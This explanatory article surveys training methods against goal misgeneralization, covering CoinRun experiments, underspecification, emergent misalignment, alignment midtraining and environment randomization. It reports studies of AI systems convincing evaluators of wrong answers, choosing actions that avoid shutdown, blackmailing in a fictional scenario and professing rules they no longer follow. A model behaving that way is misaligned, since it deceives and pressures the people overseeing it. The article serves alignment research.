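# Training methods for preventing goal misgeneralization

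## What goal misgeneralization is and what training can change

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This happens even though the feedback during training was correct, because pursuing the unintended goal required nearly the same behavior as pursuing the intended one and earned the same reward. Researchers first demonstrated the failure in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and have since described it in language models.

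The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a platform game that OpenAI describes in *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and deadly obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end, next to a wall. For the test, they put it at random reachable places. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

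Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and, as a check, made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward as before, which suggests that it had hit the displaced coin only by accident. In their *coinrun videos*, it reaches the end of the level and stays there until time runs out, with a reward of zero. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent blind to it would have, so some tendency to seek the coin may have survived.

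### Neither incompetence nor a wrong reward

What the agent learns is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reward is the number it receives at each step. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for slightly less:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, set to 0.999 in the CoinRun experiment. An agent that touches the coin at step 100 has a return of $10 \times 0.999^{100}$, or about 9, compared with 0 for an agent that never touches it. Training raises the average return over the training distribution, which is the range of situations seen in training and how often each occurs. Moving the coin for the test is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those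 seen later.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for an agent that trains on a reward $R$ and then meets a changed environment. It occurs if the agent now earns little of $R$ because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize some other reward $R'$. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they calculate two probabilities for the agent's path $\tau$: $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ assumes that something seeking a goal produced the path and averages over many possible goals, while $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ assumes that a fixed rule without a goal produced it and averages over many such rules. They count the behavior as goal misgeneralization if reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over the agent's paths. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading straight to the goal's old location were goal-directed, and 0.07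 for paths that wandered at random until they struck a memorized route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and for CoinRun they judged by watching what the agent did.

Shah and colleagues extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. By this they mean that a little tuning would get it to do so. Suppose an agent could not pick out a coin in open space, and a little tuning did not help. Its behavior might still satisfy the definition of Langosco and colleagues, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. Their definition concerns only behavior, so it does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

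Goal misgeneralization differs from a plain loss of capability. Conference slides by Langosco and colleagues give an example of capability loss in CoinRun, where changing the contrast of the image the agent receives stops its skills from carrying over. Researchers treat the two failures separately mainly because an agent that has lost its skills does little harm beyond accidents, while one that keeps them can use them to reach states its designers would never have chosen.

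The reward in CoinRun was also correct. In other cases, designers choose a flawed reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Such a system scores well on its flawed training reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on its training reward as soon as the coin moves.

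Goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from a flawed reward when the reward comes from people rather than code. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests and it learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have rewarded that answer. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, which seems right because nobody can be certain what the reward would have been for questions the raters did not see.

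### Why a correct reward can leave the goal open

In the CoinRun training levels, getting the coin and going to the right end take the same moves. Going to the right end is therefore a proxy goal, a goal other than the intended one that calls for nearly the same behavior in training but not elsewhere. It works because coins and right-hand walls appear together in those levels. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. Image classifiers pick up spurious correlations too. Shah and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it.

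A distinguishing situation is one in which pursuing the proxy goal leads to a worse result under the intended goal. A coin on a high ledge halfway through the level creates one, because an agent that merely runs right will miss it, whereas the same agent would collect a coin on the ground in its path. Training may include a few distinguishing situations and still go wrong. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which formally defines these situations, points out that if they are rare enough, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses very little average return.

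Underspecification means that several different rules fit the training data equally well, so more data of the same kind will not separate them. Shah and colleagues give an example in which an assistant learns a traveler's taste in flights from two past choices. It scores each flight by cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night, with a weight on each. The traveler dislikes all three, with weights of $(-1, -5, -3)$. In one of the choices, the traveler took a nonstop night flight at cost 7 over a one-stop night flight at cost 4 and a one-stop day flight at cost 8. The true weights score these at $-10$, $-12$ and $-13$, so the nonstop flight scores highest. But the weights $(1, -5, 2)$, which describe someone who likes expensive flights and night flights, score them at 9, 1 and 3, and the nonstop flight again scores highest. The other past choice also fits both sets of weights, because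 the dislike of stops decides it too. An assistant that learns the wrong weights can later book the flight the traveler would like least, even though every example it learned from was correct.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the one a system learns depends on inductive bias, the learning method's tendency to settle on some rules rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. They trained it where chests were plentiful and keys scarce, then tested it with the proportions reversed. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half the keys.

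Inductive biases are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following color over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in similar mazes on crosses, diamonds, plusses and rings of several colors, and shape tended to matter more. Even a single training run can produce two proxies. The CoinRun agent consists of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the expected return. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, while the actor kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 trials.

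There is a simple mathematical picture of how training breaks such ties. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, consider a system that is a blend of fixed policies with weights $w_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Policy $i$ earns an average training reward of $r_i$, and training adjusts only the numbers $z_i$ so as to raise the overall average $J = \sum_i w_i r_i$. Gradient ascent then changes each $z_i$ at the rate $w_i (r_i - J)$. Apply this to CoinRun, and let "get the coin" and "go right" both earn the highest reward available, $r$. The gap between them changes at the rate

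$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(z_{\text{coin}} - z_{\text{right}}) = (w_{\text{coin}} - w_{\text{right}})(r - J)$$

While worse policies still hold some weight, $r$ is greater than $J$, so training widens the lead of whichever of the two began with more weight. Real networks are not blends of fixed policies, and this picture is only a guide. Still, Barzdukas and colleagues built a small language model that behaves much like such a blend. They taught it an even mixture of two characters. One answers multiple-choice questions tagged A and refuses those tagged B, and the other does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on tag A alone raised accuracy on those questions from 40 to 63 percent and drove accuracy on tag B from 40 percent to zero. Apart from the tags, the questions were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

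### Language models and emergent misalignment

Goal misgeneralization can occur in a language model without reinforcement learning or even a change to the model's parameters. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. In each example, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question. For example, when told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and after being told 6, it correctly answered 8. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering", and an expression without unknowns distinguishes between the two.

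Much recent work on language models tests remedies on a related failure called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example causes broad bad behavior. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset.) In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned on code with hidden security holes suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question. As in CoinRun, the training was underspecified, since examples of code leave open how the model should answer everything else. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) uses the effect to compare several changes to the training process. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that answers became more harmful the closer a question lay to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation.

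In CoinRun, the reward was correct and the agent behaved well in the training levels, whereas fine-tuning on insecure code taught the model bad behavior from the start. Emergent misalignment also need not involve a goal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad yet uneven across questions, and suggest that it may partly consist in the model forgetting its earlier safety training. A method that prevents it may therefore not help with an agent that runs past the coin. Emergent misalignment is also an unreliable test bed because it is inconsistent across models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect of insecure code in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models they tried.

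### Where a developer can intervene

In its simplest form, one step of training looks like this:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta \, \nabla_\theta V(\pi_{\theta_k}; \Lambda)$$

The network's parameters are $\theta$, the training distribution is $\Lambda$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Almost everything a developer can change appears in this line, and the methods below are roughly in the order a developer would encounter them.

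The first thing to choose is the starting model $\theta_0$, including its size and what it learned earlier, because training can enlarge any advantage one goal already has over another.

The developer of a CoinRun agent can also change $\Lambda$, either by moving the coin in some training levels, which makes the failure rarer, or by having an algorithm search for levels in which the agent performs furthest below the best possible. If the data are a fixed set of recordings, the developer can do neither, and can only give more weight to the few examples in which the coin is not by the wall, or otherwise correct for the correlation between coin and wall.

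The policy $\pi$ acts on an input. The CoinRun agent's input is an image that doesn't show what the goal is, but a developer can add the goal to the input in words. A stranger option with language models is to request the unwanted behavior in the training prompts and leave the request out after training.

Training can also change the update rule. An extra term can keep a model close to its earlier behavior during fine-tuning, so that training on a narrow task does not change how it behaves on others. A developer can also train several policies that fit the data equally well but behave differently on other inputs, and choose between them afterwards. If it is still unclear which policy is right, the agent can ask a person or do something safe when it is uncertain, such as when it finds a coin in an unfamiliar place.

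Searching for failures requires a trained model. People or programs look for inputs that make it misbehave, and the developer adds those inputs to its training. Some inputs can't be produced in advance, so the search has to use partial descriptions of a situation or disturb the model's internal activations directly. Once this training is finished, the developer can test the system on distribution shifts that were kept out of training. Even a good result covers only the situations somebody thought to try, which leaves open whether any finite set of situations could rule out every proxy goal.

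## Choosing the starting model: pretraining, scale and earlier training

The CoinRun agents began with random parameters, so they had no concept of a coin before training. Most systems now begin with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text or images in a stage called pretraining.

Pretraining could make goal misgeneralization less likely because it supplies concepts such as "coin". A network trained from scratch to collect a coin has to learn to detect coins from pixels, while the proxy "keep moving right" needs very little perception. If the network can already detect coins, the intended goal is not much harder to learn than the proxy. But pretraining also supplies concepts such as "wall" and "end of the level", along with habits such as completing a familiar phrase, and training can reinforce any of these instead. Training tends to strengthen whichever goal is ahead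 early on, so pretraining helps if it puts the intended goal ahead, which it may not do.

Early experiments with language models suggested that pretraining helps models learn from examples that break a spurious correlation, but does not remove the need for such examples. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) found that pretrained models lost much less accuracy under distribution shift than older kinds of network, but that larger pretrained models were not necessarily more robust than smaller ones. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu et al., 2020) traced the advantage of pretrained models to a small number of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, where the spurious correlation did not hold. Pretrained models generalized well from these counterexamples, but did as badly as models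 trained from scratch when the counterexamples were scarce.

A public contest then collected tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes 11 of them and sorts them by cause. One cause is a distractor task, an easy task that a model can confuse with the real one. For example, a prompt asks for a new ending to a famous quotation, and a model that knows the quotation recites the original instead. On several of the tasks, performance improved again in the largest models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) suggests that small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do what the prompt asks. That is encouraging, but the prompts in these tests state the real task. The CoinRun agent gets no such statement, so following instructions better would not help it.

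### Model size in recent experiments

Newer results do not show that larger models avoid spurious correlations. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3, an open language model whose three sizes share the same fine-tuning data. All three picked up accidental patterns from that data. They gave short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and they used a particular format for math solutions when the question included a character's backstory. The smallest model showed the patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 124 spurious correlations on 15 models that handle images as well as text, and found that even the best models at the time often relied on them.

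Larger models may be more prone to emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much more harm fine-tuning on insecure code did than fine-tuning on secure code. Across 13 models, this difference correlated with size at 0.67. The two open models that showed the effect in both training runs had 235 and 671 billion parameters. Models that behaved better before fine-tuning also deteriorated more, even after the researchers controlled for size.

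*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size among eight open models. This may be compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's result, because several of the eight have between 4 and 31 billion parameters, far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect. Two of the eight also lost more than five percentage points of capability during fine-tuning, which can lower a model's score without changing its dispositions.

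*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports one steady trend among smaller models, though from a different kind of training. The models learned repeatedly from their own answers to harmful requests, with the word "Excellent" as a fixed cue. Across six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger the model, the more its misalignment increased. This is probably partly because the smaller models already complied more often and had less room to get worse. The paper's explanation is that larger models respond more strongly to their prompts, which gives the training a stronger signal to amplify.

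### Changing how pretraining documents portray AI

A developer who controls pretraining can also try to change the behavior a model starts with. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage known as midtraining. For one model, they added synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well, making up about 1 percent of the data. They then asked each model to choose between two actions, one misaligned but useful for goals such as avoiding shutdown.

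The added documents cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Filtering out text about AI helped less, leaving the rates at 31 and 22 percent. After fine-tuning into chat assistants, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time and the model trained on the added documents did so 9 percent of the time. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. However, the documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, and the tests measured choices between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

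OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same kind of documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on math, code and other reasoning problems, and left out safety training so that it would not obscure the result. The documents still made a difference on the questions from Tice and colleagues, but a smaller one. In more realistic chat tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did about as well as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. In tests of the models as agents, neither differed clearly from a model trained without such documents.

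Anthropic had more success. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, argue that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining where its safety training has gaps. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This lowered the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65 to 19 percent. The gains from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI used different documents, and its reinforcement learning was not aimed at harmlessness. Either difference may explain some of the disagreement between the results. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how their methods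 scale.

These tests measure many kinds of misbehavior. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came closer to testing goal misgeneralization by setting up two goals that fit the same training data. Their models assign crews to trading voyages. One goal is to pick the cheapest crew. The other is to follow an invented charter, which ranks qualified crews by criteria such as how few voyages they have had that year and never mentions cost. Both goals led to the same crew in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples.

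Midtraining determined which goal GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, adopted. After training on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, it chose the charter's crew in 90 percent of the cases where the goals conflicted. After training on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, it chose the cheapest crew in 92 percent. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, mostly chose the cheapest crew whichever documents it was trained on, so scale helped here by letting the documents have an effect.

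But the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the cheapest crew, the charter model's rate fell from 90 to 13 percent. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as readily as before. Much of the effect also came from worked examples in the documents. In a 12 billion parameter model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following from 22 to 65 percent, but only to 37 percent when the documents described the rules without applying them. And when the researchers used reinforcement learning in place of worked answers in the fine-tuning of another model, the advantage over a model that had never read about the charter shrank from 34 to 8 percentage points. (Midtraining can also teach a model invented words for use in later training prompts, a method that belongs with changes to the training input.)

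The finding about the 164 examples fits well with Tu and colleagues' finding. A pretrained model can learn a lot from a few distinguishing situations, and it can learn the wrong lesson if the answers given for them are wrong.

### How earlier goals survive later training

A starting model may already have been trained on another task. Brown and Young studied how this earlier training affects a small agent in an 8-by-8 maze. The agent received a reward for reaching an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and a small penalty for each step that didn't reach it. The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. Adding mazes with a distractor object, which had no effect on the reward, brought the total to 298.

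Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs, some with colors or shapes that no training goal had used. They used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then predicted the agent's preferences in the remaining quarter from the differences in scores. Excluding near ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly 89.73 percent of the time. This shows that an agent's choices are consistent with each other, but not that anyone could have predicted them from its training.

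Shape usually mattered more than color, and crosses mattered most. Goals from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order could therefore change the result considerably, but only when the goals shared a feature.

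Brown and Young's method for predicting all this, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers $w$, one for each color and shape. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $v = \phi \cdot S w$, where the matrix $S$ describes how readily the agent learns about each feature and how far learning about one spills over to others. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the chance of the agent reaching it is $p = e^v/(1+e^v)$. The method then simulates training by adjusting $w$ in small steps to raise

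$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The term $h(p)$ rewards some randomness, to allow for agents that learn their task imperfectly. The slope of $J$ with respect to $w$ is $(1-\tau v)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi$, so learning stops once the goal's value $v$ reaches $1/\tau$. A second stage of training starts from the final $w$ of the first stage.

A shared feature can reduce how much the agent learns about a new one. Suppose that $\tau = 0.5$, all the numbers in $w$ start at zero, and the agent learns about every feature equally fast with no spillover. Training on a red diamond continues until its value is 2, with 1 from red and 1 from diamond. A red cross then already has a value of 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 1 more, with 0.5 going to red and 0.5 to cross.

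| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

To use the method on real agents, Brown and Young first fitted 57 numbers, which make up $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$, to the choices of agents they had already trained. The fitted feature strength is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, the color of the maze walls. Before training a new agent, a developer can then enter the planned sequence of goals and get a forecast of how often the agent would choose each of two objects.

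On training sequences not used for fitting, the average mismatch between forecast and actual choices was 0.153, where 0 is perfect and giving every outcome equal odds scores 0.368. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also forecast the choices of two-stage agents much better than equal odds did. Using only the last stage raised the mismatch to 0.207, while ignoring the order of the stages raised it only to 0.155, so knowing an agent's earlier training improved the forecasts much more than knowing the order.

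### What a developer can infer

A larger model may learn the intended goal more easily, but it may equally apply an unintended lesson in more situations. Choosing a larger model is therefore not a defense against proxy goals, and a developer who moves to one should repeat the tests done on the smaller model. The same uncertainty applies to fine-tuning methods that keep pretrained features intact, since some of those features may support the proxy.

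A more useful check is to put the candidate models in distinguishing situations before any further training and see which goal their behavior already favors. Asking the models is not enough, because the charter model kept endorsing a charter it no longer followed. The developer should also find out what the model was previously trained on, though this may be impossible if the model comes from another company. If effort is limited, the results of Baines and colleagues favor checking the fine-tuning data for a few misleading examples over working on the starting model.

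The maze experiments support the general idea that earlier goals can outlast later training, but their details probably do not carry over to large models. Brown and Young used one type of network, trained each agent once and never went beyond two stages. The agents also started from random parameters, without the kind of pretraining that gives a language model its concepts. The most important limitation is that the forecasts depend on a complete list of ten features whose values add up. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, and the model's goals may not break down into features that add up.

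## Varying the training environments

After choosing a starting model, a developer can change its training environments to include distinguishing situations, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved. This is harder when nobody knows yet what the proxy will be, and the developer then has to start from the features that never change in training.

### Finding what stays constant

The first step is to list those features. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end and next to a wall, and the agent always starts on the left. Some constants come from training settings and are easy to overlook. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so collecting shields was nearly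 always useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Lengthening the training episodes to 100 steps fixed the problem.

The developer then decides which constants could serve as a proxy goal, meaning that an agent could rely on them and still earn nearly full reward. The behavior of other agents can be such a constant. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and often trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When they substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated penalties. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

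Next, the developer randomizes these constants, preferably independently, and checks that the reward is still correct in the new situations. The CoinRun reward depends only on touching the coin, so it stays correct wherever the coin is, provided the agent can reach it. A reward for reaching the right end would also have worked in the original levels, but would be wrong once the coin moved. Recorded demonstrations need the same check, because a recording of an agent running right shows the wrong behavior if the coin is now behind it.

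### Domain randomization

Robotics researchers use domain randomization to train a system in simulation and then run it in the real world. They vary the simulator so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. Every training image had random lighting, a slightly different camera position and up to ten distractor objects. The researchers gave every surface a random color, gradient or checker pattern, with no attempt at realism. Since the target's color kept changing, the network could recognize it only by shape and size.

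On 480 real photographs, the networks were off by about 1.5 centimeters on average. A robot using two of the networks picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts. Both the kind and the amount of variation in training mattered. When the researchers left out distractors, the error on photographs with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters, while the error on photographs of the object alone barely changed. Accuracy also fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. But the networks could handle some distractors they had not seen in training. One trained with geometric shapes as distractors found a can of Spam among unfamiliar groceries in 9 of 10 trials.

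*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes the training objective as an average over two kinds of properties. In slightly expanded notation, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x,e}\big[\ell(f(o(x,e)),\,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ stands for the relevant properties, such as the object's position, and $e$ for the irrelevant ones, such as its texture. Together they produce the image $o(x,e)$. The network $f$ predicts the answer $y$ from this image, and $\ell$ measures the error. If $y$ does not depend on $e$, minimizing this average encourages the network to ignore $e$.

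Moving the coin in CoinRun doesn't quite fit this description, because the right moves depend on where the coin is. The irrelevant property is the coin's position relative to the wall. Changing the colors of the image would not change that relation, so it could not teach the agent to look for the coin.

### Procedural generation

In a game, a program can generate the variation. Procedural generation builds each level from a random seed, which determines the layout, the obstacles and the enemies. OpenAI used it in CoinRun to find out how many levels an agent needs before it can play new ones. With the better of the two main network designs, the agents solved the following percentages of levels:

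| Number of training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The number of training levels needed depends on the task. In a maze game where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, a gap between training and test performance remained at 32,000 levels and had almost closed at 64,000. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to generalize. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. These agents seemed to make good progress, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

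Training on more levels can make an agent more capable without correcting its goal. Langosco and colleagues' agents trained on far more levels than they needed to play new ones well, but still ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues list diverse training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has memorized a few levels lacks the skill to pursue any goal in a new one. Adding more levels of the same kind may therefore turn an incompetent agent into a competent one with the wrong goal.

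### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ignored it in testing, and larger shares reduced this further. The large effect at 2 percent is surprising because an agent that always ran right would have lost at most about 2 percent of its training return.

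The share needed can differ from 2 percent, and was roughly 1 to 10 percent in the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The 2 percent figure also comes from a favorable test, because the agents had already trained on some levels like the test levels, with coins at random places.

In a harder test, Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training, then placed it anywhere in the level during testing. The agents still collected it, so this small amount of variation was enough for them to learn to go to the coin, even in places where they had never seen one.

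A similar experiment in a maze was less successful. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. During testing, the agents went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that "go to the corner, then look around" earns full reward when the region is small. A similar strategy could also work in the last fifth of a CoinRun level, but agents there learned the intended goal. The two teams used different games and learning algorithms, so it is hard to tell what caused the different results. Developers should not assume that what an agent learns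 from a small range of variation will generalize to a large one.

### Why randomizing one feature is not enough

Langosco and colleagues placed the goal at random locations in the maze when they trained the agents that later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The agents therefore could not use location as a proxy for the goal, but the goal's color and shape still always appeared together.

This problem grows quickly with the number of features that coincide with the goal. Suppose that every coin in CoinRun is at the right end of the level, beside a wall and under a lamp. An agent could learn to go right, to find the wall or to find the lamp. In each level, each of these three features either leads to the coin or leads elsewhere, which makes $2^3 = 8$ combinations. If the developer moves the coin, the wall and the lamp together, only going right stops leading to the coin.

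| Features randomized | Combinations in training | Proxies that always find the coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | Right end, wall, lamp |
| Position | 2 of 8 | Wall, lamp |
| Position and wall | 4 of 8 | Lamp |
| Position, wall and lamp | 8 of 8 | None |

With $k$ such features, the developer has to break the link between the coin and each of them, and there are $2^k$ combinations of features. Ten features give 1,024 combinations. Twenty give more than a million, and a training set of 100,000 levels could include fewer than a tenth of those.

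Breaking one link at a time takes only $k$ new kinds of level and makes each single-feature proxy fail somewhere, but it doesn't rule out proxies that combine features. With three features, an agent could go wherever at least two of them point and always find the coin. That rule fails only in levels where two or more links are broken. If each link breaks independently in 2 percent of 100,000 levels, about 2,000 levels break any particular link, but only about 118 break two or more. If each link breaks half the time, about 50,000 levels break two or more.

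A developer probably does not need to include every combination of features. If one is missing, the model could learn a rule such as "get the coin unless the wall is missing and the lamp is on the left", but training is unlikely to produce such a contrived rule when a simpler one works equally well. The trouble comes from simple proxies that still work in training because two or three features always change together.

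### Environments for language-model agents

Developers now train language models as agents that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. An environment for such an agent consists of tasks, tools and a way to check success. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents trained in environments that are too similar may overfit to surface patterns.

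Adding environments seems to help. *RLVE* (2025) compares training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments with automatically checkable answers. All four models tested performed better on 50 held-out environments as the number of training environments grew. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments improved a model's math more than 25,000 real programming problems did, although this comparison changes the kind of problem as well as the number of environments. In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 to 75 tool-use environments brought a larger gain than going from 75 to 85. The paper suggests that the later environments overlapped with earlier ones, but the second step also added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

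The number of training environments is a poor measure of how much they differ. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) separates three practices that researchers call environment scaling: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with new rules. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) adds that the usual measures of diversity compare task descriptions or subject areas, and may miss what a model learns.

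An experiment at Meta supports this concern. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on one of four text environments at a time and tested it on the other three. As training went on, performance in the unseen environments fell. Surface similarity did not predict which environment would transfer best. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared the model for tasks in a simulated laboratory better than household tasks did, even though household tasks look much more like laboratory work. Adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the model's observations consistently improved its performance in other environments. This applies domain randomization to text and requires no new environment.

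Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, used domain randomization more directly. They trained a 3 billion parameter model on about 4,000 altered examples covering 16 kinds of change, such as typos, duplicate tools with the wrong parameters and misleading tool descriptions. They deliberately left out errors that occur while a tool is running, such as timeouts. These errors lowered the accuracy of a model trained on clean examples, and training on altered examples recovered about 27 percent of that loss. The two models did about equally well on clean inputs. Zhou and colleagues think the model trained on altered examples learned to retry more persistently.

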